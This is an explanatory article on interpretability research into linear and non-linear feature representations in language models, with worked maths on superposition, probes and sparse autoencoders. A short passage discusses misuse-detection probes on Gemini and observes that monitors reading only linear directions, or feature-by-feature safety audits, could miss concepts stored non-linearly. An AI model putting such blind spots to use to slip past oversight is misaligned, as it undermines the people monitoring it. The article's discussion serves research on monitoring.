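# Non-linear features in neural networks

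## Features, layers and the linear representation hypothesis

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. These steps use millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically until the outputs are good. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned and how it computes with that information. Most of their work rests on the assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, that a network stores each piece of information as a direction in a space of numbers. A non-linear feature is a piece of information that a network stores in some other way. Researchers disagree about how many such features large networks contain and what would count as finding one.

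Part of the trouble is that "concept" and "feature" mean different things. A concept is a property of the input that a researcher asks about, such as "mentions a country", while a feature is a unit of information that the network is thought to store or use. The two may not match, so a failed search for a concept may only mean that the network represents the input with different features.

### Inside a layer

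A basic layer first applies a linear map to a list of numbers, making each output a weighted sum of the inputs, usually plus a constant. It then applies a non-linearity, which is a fixed non-linear function, to each result separately. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a layer with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ might compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, then apply ReLU. The input (3, 1) gives (2, 3), which ReLU doesn't change. The input (1, 3) gives (−2, 3), which ReLU changes to (0, 3). Without the non-linearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

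A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it outputs for a given input, with one entry per neuron. In a large model, this vector has thousands of entries. Researchers agree that activation functions such as ReLU make a network's computation non-linear, but they disagree about how the activation vector represents information between those non-linear steps.

Modern language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one activation vector per token at every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector that runs through the whole model as a communication channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write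 one full step as

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads assigns weights to the tokens in the text and copies over a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each token separately. It maps the vector into a wider space, typically four times as wide, applies a non-linearity, and maps the result back. Models also rescale the vector before a layer reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Both accounts mostly leave this step out of their equations, but it becomes important if the length of a vector might carry information.

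Researchers look for directions in the residual stream, and rarely for single entries, because no individual entry has a special status. If someone rotated the entire stream and adjusted all the weights to match, the model's outputs would stay the same. Inside an MLP, however, the non-linearity acts on each entry separately, so single neurons can matter.

A circuit is a set of connected parts, usually spread over several layers, that together produce a behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated sequences, such as predicting C after the tokens A B C A B. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at the first C contains information about B. A later head, working at the second B, gives high weight to the first C and raises the probability of predicting C. Elhage and colleagues call this later head an induction head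 and found it only in models with at least two attention layers. The prediction depends on both heads, so it is a little awkward to attribute it to a single layer.

### Directions and the tools that look for them

An activation vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A direction is an arrow of length one, such as $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. We project an activation vector onto $d$ by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. For $a = (2, 1)$, the projection is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The projection measures how far the vector extends along $d$. The part of the vector at right angles to $d$ doesn't affect it, so $(4, -0.5)$ also has projection 2.

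If a network stores "mentions a country" along $d$, a researcher can read the concept from the projection of $a$ onto $d$, and can edit it by moving $a$ along $d$. Adding $3d$ to $a$ gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5, while subtracting $2d$ gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. Neither edit changes the part of $a$ at right angles to $d$.

Researchers rarely know the direction beforehand, so they learn it from examples. They collect activation vectors, label each one for the concept, and fit a probe, a small model that predicts the label from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, which amounts to projecting the vector onto a direction and applying a threshold. A non-linear probe, often a small MLP, can also detect curved or conditional patterns. Either kind shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues warn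 that later layers may never use what a probe decodes, and that a flexible enough probe may compute the concept from other information.

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes the activation vector in the middle of a run by adding a direction, deleting the component along a direction, or swapping in values from a run on another input. If the output shifts as predicted, the network was relying on what the researcher changed. A null result is weaker evidence, since the network may keep a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

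Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need to be given a concept to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector $a$ as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimises $\|a - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ lists how strongly each one contributes, and the second term pushes most of those strengths to zero. The method always produces a list of directions, regardless of how the network represents its features.

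### More features than dimensions

A dictionary can have more directions than the space has dimensions, but those directions can't all be at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a network can store features this way. It trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

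Five features stored in two dimensions, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also shows up with strength 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU with a small negative bias removes both kinds of error, provided that few features are active at once. This arrangement is called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are only roughly at right angles. The features are still stored linearly, but reading them without interference takes a non-linear step.

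A space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, because that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing a feature linearly from reading it linearly, and shows that even when both are required, the number of features a layer can hold is exponential in its number of neurons. Lack of room is therefore a poor argument for non-linear storage. Large language models may work this way, but that is less certain than the toy networks suggest. Researchers usually cite neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts as evidence, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise when a network has more dimensions than it needs.

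### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea that meaning lies along directions is older than transformers. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors of a language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is very close to the vector for "queen". To measure the effect, they wrote 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?" and answered each by adding and subtracting vectors and taking the nearest word. With their largest vectors, they answered 39.6% correctly, while guessing gets a small fraction of a percent.

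That was a striking result for a model not trained on analogies, but the same arithmetic failed on most of the questions. Later tests also gave little support for a general law. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its modern form in their 2022 work on superposition, which separated two claims. The first is that an activation vector breaks down into features that can be understood independently. The second is that each feature has a direction $W_i$, so that features with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ together produce the vector $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$. They added that the features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation vector is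 linear. They also conceded that whether a representation counts as linear depends on how features are defined. They considered three definitions and leaned towards properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they were not strongly attached to this choice.

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar and found 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

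### A strong form and a weak one

In the essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that the usual slogan, that networks represent features as directions, can refer to two different claims. The weak form is that "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form considerable and the strong form much more speculative, because a long list of successes is little evidence about what the same methods failed to find.

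The strong form is also easier to refute than the weak one. If "all" means all, a single clear counterexample is enough, though Smith's looser "vast majority" would take many. No counterexample can refute the weak form because, as Lee and colleagues observe, its defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They recommend that researchers drop the general question and make claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of data.

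*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though the version it rejects also requires the directions to be universal and cleanly separated from each other. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Many papers still assume the linear representation hypothesis despite these doubts. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis. Of the 67 distinct papers in their table, 42 assume it, mostly to justify a linear method, and 20 examine it empirically, with two papers in both groups. These proportions are rough, since the 67 papers are a small part of the 612 found in the survey's search, and Lee and colleagues themselves write only of "a substantial fraction". Results obtained with linear tools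 remain valid as observations, but the imbalance matters because nobody knows whether a non-linear alternative would have done better where none was tried.

### What is at issue

Whether networks store some concepts non-linearly within a layer is an open question, as is what evidence would show it. Three points complicate this question. First, a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear. For example, a network may represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions and still add that feature to the activation vector. Second, a network can write features differently from how it reads them. In the pentagon example, it writes them as a simple sum but needs a ReLU to read them. Third, a probe may find information that the network does not use.

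A small example shows what linear tools could miss. Suppose a layer's two activations $(a_1, a_2)$ are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for sentences that mention a country, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for sentences that do not. Both groups average to (0, 0), so the common method of subtracting one average from the other finds no direction. No straight line separates the groups, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. The non-linear probe $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a_1 - a_2)$ classifies all four correctly, returning 2 for sentences that mention a country and 0 for the rest.

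Developers now want to rely on such tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes meant to catch people who use Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks and similar harms. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activation vectors. The probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, a weakness with no obvious connection to linearity. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports better accuracy after replacing the usual linear readout with a small recurrent model. That gain isn't evidence of non-linear storage either, since the new model combines information across many tokens and was trained on a large amount of new data. But a monitor that reads only directions would miss a dangerous concept stored in the manner of the four-point example.

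*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colours as smooth curves and surfaces. Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct these shapes accurately, but they tend to spread a single curve over many dictionary entries, several of which respond to overlapping stretches of it. As a result, someone who inspects the entries one at a time won't see the curve.

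That matters for a proposal in AI safety to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. Smith traces the proposal to the 2022 paper on superposition and doubts that it is a good strategy if the strong form of the hypothesis is false. A concept stored some other way could be missing from the list, or appear only as fragments that no reviewer would recognise.

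## What makes a representation linear or non-linear

Researchers may mean any of four things when they call a representation linear. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional, so a single direction is enough to store it. The second is that features combine by addition, so the activation vector is a sum of contributions, one for each feature present. The third is that length encodes intensity, so a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. The fourth is that each feature is linearly readable, so a linear function of the activation vector recovers its value with little error.

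Each of the four properties can fail while others hold, and some disputes over whether a feature is "really" linear are about which properties a feature needs to count as linear. The properties are easy to treat as one because a feature whose direction is at right angles to every other feature's has all four. Elhage and colleagues came close to treating them as one in 2022. Their formula for the activation vector assumes one direction per feature, scaling and addition, and they counted linear readability among the benefits of storing features this way.

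### Addition and scaling

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that some language models place the days of the week, in order, around a circle. A circle spans two dimensions, and the paper includes a formal test for whether such a feature splits into simpler ones. An early version started a debate about whether having several dimensions makes a feature non-linear. In reply, Engels and colleagues separated two claims within the linear representation hypothesis: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that a model's state is a sparse sum of representations. They reject only the first. They write that their circles are "linear" because each one lies in a small linear subspace, and "non-linear" because that subspace has more than one dimension.

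Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper on superposition, revisited its definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. He conceded that the definition had conflated one-dimensionality with mathematical linearity, and he proposed using "linear" only for the latter. On his account, a representation is linear if its features combine by addition and scaling a feature's contribution changes only its intensity, regardless of the number of dimensions.

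He argues that if some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work can continue with small changes. If features don't add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board", and researchers must revisit basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. Addition matters because a layer applies a linear map $M$ to the activation vector, and $M(u + v) = Mu + Mv$. When features add, a researcher can work out what $M$ does to each feature separately and then add the results. For 30 features that are each either present or absent, that means studying 30 vectors. If every combination had its own unrelated vector, there would be $2^{30}$, or about a billion, to study.

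Scaling also restricts the shapes that a multi-dimensional feature can take. Moving outward from zero along a ray can change the feature's strength but not its meaning, so any change in meaning has to be a change of angle. The disc of colours in the LessWrong post *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features* meets this condition because hue is the angle and intensity is the distance from the centre.

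Olah thinks most of the older evidence for linearity still holds under the new definition. A probe for one fixed meaning, such as a particular shade of orange, works along a single ray, and a ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature. But the disc has infinitely many rays and none is special, so nobody can list its features one by one.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, turned the scaling condition into a geometric test. An activation vector on a ray can vary along its own direction, by getting longer or shorter, while one on a circle around zero can vary only at right angles to itself. So they split each activation vector into a part along the directions in which nearby activations vary and a part at right angles to those directions. They trained a small network both to add modulo 53 (clock arithmetic with 53 hours), for which it used two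 circles, and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. When they kept only the part along the local directions, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the perpendicular part, it could still add but reproduced the list much less accurately. This network had enough dimensions to keep its features at right angles to one another, and its circles were nearly perfect, so I expect the split to be less clean in a language model.

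### Writing a feature and reading it

Olah also suggested that a definition might need a third condition, that features be "almost linearly readable". For well-separated one-dimensional features, this follows from addition and scaling. It may not follow for points on a curve, because neighbouring points have nearly the same direction, so a linear function gives them nearly the same value. He suspected that networks bend these curves through extra dimensions to separate neighbouring points, in which case some of the apparent noise around a circle would be part of the representation. He was unsure how to state the condition and whether it belongs in the definition.

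Even when a feature is one-dimensional, the network can write it along one vector while a linear probe reads it with another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives each feature $i$ a representation vector $a_i$ and a probe vector $b_i$. The network writes the feature with strength $z_i$ along $a_i$, so the activation vector is $\sum_i z_i a_i$. The probe succeeds if the dot product of $b_i$ with the activation vector is within a small error $\epsilon$ of $z_i$. This requires $b_i$ to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, though the representation vectors can be far from perpendicular to one another.

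Suppose a network represents "cat" along the direction (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 gives the activation vector (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this vector onto the "cat" direction gives 2.6 instead of 2, because "happy" adds 0.6. Its dot product with the probe vector (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to "happy", is exactly 2. For "happy", the probe vector (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1.

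Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the vector a researcher adds to a network's activations (a representation vector) and the vector used to read a feature from them (a probe vector) are different kinds of mathematical object. In a network without layer normalisation, someone could double the first entry of every activation vector and adjust the weights to keep the outputs the same. The representation vector for "cat" would then change from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and its probe vector from (1, −0.75) to (0.5, −0.75), so the angle between them would grow from 37 to 56 degrees. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of separate claims, which concern offsets between activations, decoding, sums of features or subspaces. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the others.

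When features outnumber dimensions, a linear function may not be able to read them even if the representation is their sum, as with the five features on a pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that if at most $k$ out of $m$ features are present at once, a non-linear method can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$. A linear method needs roughly $k^2$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the dimensions it needs, compared with roughly doubling them for a non-linear method.

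The same features can be represented linearly in one network and non-linearly in another. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call superposition linear or non-linear according to the decoder it requires. They trained small networks with a ReLU to compress and reconstruct 12 features with cyclic correlations, like those between the months of the year. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, where correlated neighbours help to reconstruct each other and a linear decoder can use the overlap. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, which need the ReLU, although the features were added in the same way in both arrangements.

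A linear probe can also detect a property that does not add a fixed vector to the representation. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a code for coloured shapes with one neuron each for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. The sum of the first two neurons' activations detects red without error. But changing blue to red adds (1, 0, −1, 0) for a square and (0, 1, 0, −1) for a circle, so red makes no fixed contribution to the vector. According to the essay, this code has no "red" feature, even though a linear probe would find one.

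Many probing studies test only whether a flat boundary separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, which is a weaker condition than being able to read the feature linearly with small error. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that this difference affects what later layers can compute. If two features can be read linearly with small error, a single MLP layer can compute whether both are present and whether either is, and the results are again linearly readable. If the features are only separable, the gap between inputs with and without a feature can be arbitrarily small, and there may be no MLP layer that makes even "both" and "either" separable.

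*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) makes a related point about image models. Suppose a layer outputs (0, 0) when neither of two features is present, (1, 0) for feature A alone and (0, 1) for feature B alone. A probe trained on these three cases would detect B by checking whether the second entry exceeds 0.5. If the features add, A and B together give (1, 1), and the probe correctly detects B in this new combination. If A and B together give (3, −1) instead, the probe misses B. A straight line still separates the cases with B from those without it, but a researcher would need examples with both features to find it.

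### Three small cases

Let an activation vector be $(A, B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are bits (0 or 1). Each bit has all four properties. Their exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of them is 1. Its layout matches the earlier four-point example, where a linear probe could not find "mentions a country".

Turning XOR on adds (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the vector (0, 0), but it adds (−1, 0) or (0, −1) to the vector (1, 1), so XOR makes no fixed contribution. XOR also doesn't consistently rise or fall with the vector's length, since it is true at length 1 and false at lengths 0 and 1.41. For any linear function $f$, with or without a constant, $f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)$. If $f$ computed XOR correctly, the left side would be 0 and the right side 2. So $f$ is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of the four vectors, and its largest error is no smaller than if it always answered 0.5.

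A network could represent the hour as a point on a circle, with the twelve hours at equal angles, so that 12 o'clock is at (1, 0), 3 o'clock at (0, 1) and 6 o'clock at (−1, 0). The hour then needs two directions, but it still combines with other features by addition. If "mentions a person" has a third axis, 3 o'clock plus a person is (0, 1, 1). The hour can also scale if the network uses the radius for intensity, in which case (0, 2) is a stronger 3 o'clock.

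Whether the hour is linearly readable depends on which quantity the researcher wants to read. Linear functions recover the two coordinates exactly. They can't recover the hour as a number from 0 to 11, because a linear function gives every pair of opposite hours the same total, while 0 + 6 is 6 and 5 + 11 is 16. Any such function is off by at least 2.5 for at least one hour. A linear function with a threshold can detect whether it is 3 o'clock, but with little room for noise. The projection onto (0, 1) is 1 at 3 o'clock and 0.87 at 2 and 4 o'clock, so a threshold of 0.93 separates them. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) draws this distinction for weekdays: Monday is a linearly separable point on the week, even though the week as a whole may not be one-dimensional.

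A number can be stored as a length along one axis and still be represented non-linearly. Suppose a single activation holds a bank balance, with 3 for a credit of 3 and −3 for a debt of 3, and the concept is the amount of money involved, whoever owes it. Doubling the length doubles the amount. But raising the amount from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the activation for a credit and subtracts 2 for a debt, so the amount doesn't make a fixed contribution. A linear function can't recover the amount from the activation either. Its outputs for 3 and −3 have the same sum as its outputs for 1 and −1, whereas the amounts add up to 6 and 2, so it is off by at least 1 for at least one of these four balances.

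| Concept and code | One-dimensional | Combines by addition | Length gives intensity | Linearly readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit $A$ on its own axis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| XOR of $A$ and $B$ | no | no | no | no |
| Hour on a circle | no | yes | yes, if the radius varies with intensity | coordinates yes, hour number no |
| Amount stored as a length | yes | no | yes | no |
| One of five features on a pentagon | yes | yes | yes | no, needs a ReLU |
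| Red, with one neuron per coloured shape | no | no | not separately from the shape | yes |

The single bit, the clock and the pentagon meet Olah's two conditions for a linear representation. The single bit and red pass a linear-probe test, and the clock passes only if the researcher uses the probe to predict coordinates. Someone who used probes to test Olah's definition would therefore wrongly classify red as linear and the pentagon as non-linear.

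### A definition that a test can refute

Lee and colleagues turn their advice to make one narrow claim at a time into a formal definition. It applies to a model $M$, a location $l$ in it, a feature $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. The researcher specifies the feature with a measure of error $\ell_f$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a function $y_f$ that assigns the correct value to each input. The definition has two parts.

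The part they call formation asks whether a linear function can read the feature. It holds if there are weights $W$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$. In words, the average error of the best linear readout has to stay within the tolerance. The part they call use asks whether later computation depends on the representation. It holds if a specified intervention on the activation vector changes the model's output in the way that a change in the feature should.

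The two-bit example shows why a claim needs all these details. Over all four inputs, XOR fails the formation test at any strict tolerance. If the two bits are never both 1 in the data, XOR equals $A + B$ and passes perfectly. If the next layer computes only $2A$, both bits pass the formation test, but changing $B$ doesn't affect the output, so only $A$ passes the test of use.

This definition is clearer than the slogan it replaces, but it concerns a different property from Olah's. Formation requires only that a feature be linearly readable on average, not that features add or scale. Red in the code for coloured shapes meets this definition but not Olah's conditions. Lee and colleagues list the circular representations of days and months as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, although Olah's definition allows them. Because Lee and colleagues let a feature's value be a vector,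 a circle meets their own definition if $y_f$ returns coordinates, but not if it returns the number of the day.

### Relabelling a non-linear code

The choice of $y_f$ matters because a non-linear code for one concept is often a linear code for another, stranger concept. In the bank example, the code is non-linear for the amount but linear for the signed balance. In the two-bit example, the code is non-linear for XOR but linear for the separate bits. Elhage and colleagues noted this difficulty in 2022, writing that even deliberately non-linear codes "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features".

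One of their examples packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number. With that range divided into ten steps, the code rounds the first number down to one decimal place and puts the second number in the digits after it, so 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.54. No linear function recovers the second number, since 0.14 and 0.94 both encode it as 0.4. The packed number itself can still be considered a linear feature.

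Unrestricted relabelling makes the hypothesis true of every network. Any activation vector is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its own axis, so if "the value of entry 17" counts as a feature, every representation is linear and no experiment could show otherwise. Defenders of the weak form do a milder version of this when they reject a counterexample after the fact, as Lee and colleagues complain. Fixing $y_f$ before the test prevents this, but it doesn't help anyone choose a good $y_f$.

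Some relabellings are real discoveries. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black discs from white ones but very well at telling "mine" from "yours". Anyone can work out "mine" and "yours" from the moves of the game without looking at the activations, so the claim that the network represents them linearly could have turned out to be false. A label like "the value of entry 17" can't be tested this way, because it is defined only by the activation itself. A good relabelling should also hold on new data and new combinations of features, and interventions on the new features should have consistent effects.

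We can use that last requirement to decide the two-bit case. A later layer can compute XOR from the separate bits as $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$. If other parts of the network also use $A$ or $B$ alone, the bits are the better candidates for features, and the network hasn't computed XOR yet. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* proposes this as a general hypothesis, in which networks store base features linearly and later layers derive the higher-order properties. But if everything downstream responds only to XOR, relabelling the layer as two linear bits would describe its geometry correctly but hide the non-linear feature that the network uses.

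Relabelling may also increase the number of features needed to describe some inputs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window every day. The single word "sidewalktree" would save effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take a second word, "nosidewalk". They prove a general version of this for networks that store features additively and sparsely, provided that the features present can be recovered from the activation vector and that the inputs are varied enough to cover every combination of up to $K$ features. Any alternative set of features that describes every activation exactly needs at least $K$ features for some inputs, and at least $2K$ if its dictionary is smaller than the original.

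The theory implies that sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of data shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions, usually found no shared features and never more than 15%. These results are decent evidence against the worry that linear features are arbitrary labels. They are much weaker evidence that all features are linear, because the proof assumes an additive code and comparing two dictionaries can't detect features that both missed. Lee and colleagues list a possible example of a missed feature, in a recurrent network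 (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time) that encodes a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion.

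## Why networks might favour linear codes, and what a non-linear code costs

The usual explanation for linear features is that a network can read them with little computation. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022, roughly, that every layer begins with a linear map, so a network needs extra neurons or layers to use a concept that isn't linearly readable. Training favours solutions that need fewer of these, so the concepts a network uses should be linear. This conclusion covers only concepts in use, since information that no later layer reads can take any form without requiring extra neurons or layers.

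They listed two further benefits of linear codes. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match, so even the simplest computations produce features that vary in strength. Second, a layer that has learned to respond to a direction in one context will respond to it in others, so the network needs less training data.

### What a layer can read

The vast majority of a network's arithmetic is linear. If "mentions a country" has its own direction, one set of weights lets the concept consistently excite or inhibit a neuron in the next layer. In the earlier four-point example, where the two activations have the same sign if a sentence mentions a country and opposite signs if it doesn't, no weighted sum separates the two groups. An MLP can separate them with two ReLU neurons, but it has to write the result back before a later layer can use it, which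 delays the use of the concept by a layer.

Deep networks have enough neurons to decode some non-linear codes. If a model's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, each MLP typically has 16,384 hidden neurons, and a large model has dozens of such layers. The network also needs to decode a concept only once, because every later layer can read it linearly after one MLP has written it back as a direction. The number of neurons required becomes a serious problem only if non-linear codes are common. Decoding a million concepts with two neurons each would use all the neurons in about 122 layers of this size.

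Transformers also contain parts that multiply. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by taking linear readings of both activation vectors, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies one linear reading, $q$, by another, $p$, that has passed through a non-linearity $g$. For common choices of $g$ (ReLU, GELU and SiLU), $g(p) - g(-p) = p$, so two such units can compute an exact product:

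$$g(p)\,q - g(-p)\,q = pq.$$

In the four-point example, $a_1 a_2$ is 1 for sentences that mention a country and −1 for the others. Products of two readings therefore take only slightly more computation than single readings in these models, so the argument is weak against a code that needs only one product to decode.

An ordinary ReLU layer can accurately read some features that a linear function can't, with no extra computation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two yes-or-no features, each present with probability $p$ independently of the other, share the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. One neuron reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, and another reads the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. The readings are wrong only when both features are present, because $h$ is then 0. They explain a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of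 each feature's variance, which is 95% for features present 5% of the time and 99% for features present 1% of the time. The best linear function explains 50%, however rare the features are.

So a poor score on a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent, or even that using it takes much computation. Reading features with a ReLU does depend on them rarely occurring together, though. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only one is present, a ReLU recovers it exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, the activation vector is zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with none of them.

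As in the pentagon example, the network writes these features linearly and reads them non-linearly. The argument that networks favour codes that take little computation to read is stronger against codes that are also written non-linearly.

### Packing two numbers into one

The digit-packing code of Elhage and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is non-linear in the writing. For two numbers $x$ and $y$, both at least 0 and below 1, their appendix gives the formula

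$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a whole number and $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ means rounding down. With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.62$, rounding 3.7 down gives 3, adding $y$ gives 3.62, and dividing by 10 gives $t = 0.362$. To unpack it, the network multiplies by 10 again. The whole part of 3.62 gives $x \approx 0.3$, and the fractional part gives $y = 0.62$.

The code loses the second digit of $x$. It keeps $y$ exactly, but only if $t$ is exact, since an error of 0.001 in $t$ becomes an error of 0.01 in $y$. The errors are much larger near a step, where $t = 0.399$ decodes to $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.99$, while $t = 0.401$ decodes to $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.01$.

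Without noise, the packed code is still more accurate than a linear one when $Z > 2$. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniformly distributed. A linear code that keeps only one of them, or only their average, has a total mean squared error of $1/12$ (about 0.083). Packing with ideal steps has an error of $1/(3Z^2)$, which equals the linear code's error at $Z = 2$, falls to 0.037 at $Z = 3$ and reaches 0.0033 at $Z = 10$. This agrees with the appendix, where packing is already more accurate at $Z = 3$.

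A ReLU network can't compute a sudden jump, so it has to replace each jump with a steep ramp. A ramp takes two ReLUs, one to start the climb and one to stop it. With $Z = 10$ the staircase has nine jumps, so packing takes 18 ReLUs. Unpacking takes another 18 to compute $\lfloor 10t \rfloor$, which the network can then subtract from $10t$ to get $y$. The total is 36, provided that $y$ and $10t$ can bypass the ReLUs along a linear route. Elhage and colleagues used a larger construction with 12 neurons per step, which takes 36 neurons at $Z = 3$ and would take 120 at $Z = 10$. Networks usually have four hidden neurons per dimension, so even the lower count for $Z = 10$ uses as many neurons as nine dimensions would normally have, to save one dimension.

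The ramps also introduce errors. Suppose each ramp is 0.01 wide and $x = 0.395$, halfway up the ramp from 3 to 4. The staircase returns 3.5, so with $y = 0.62$ the network stores $t = 0.412$ and later unpacks $x$ as 0.4 and $y$ as 0.12. About 9% of inputs land on a ramp. Narrowing the ramps would reduce this share but require larger weights.

Elhage and colleagues thought models were unlikely to use such codes widely. Most of a model's computation is linear, so the model would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and packing would be worthwhile only if it saved room in the residual stream across many layers. It might also be hard to learn two staircases that have to line up by gradient descent. They admitted that the example, with one dimension and two features that are always present, is a poor test of superposition, which works best with many dimensions and rare features. They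 described their belief that superposition is also the better option in large models as "just intuition".

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* makes a similar point about a code that lists which features are present and how strong they are. The list is very compact, but one wrong entry replaces a feature with an unrelated one, and gradients are of little help in correcting it. Both are good objections to codes with jumps, but they don't apply to a smooth code such as a curve, where a small error in the activations causes a small error in the concept.

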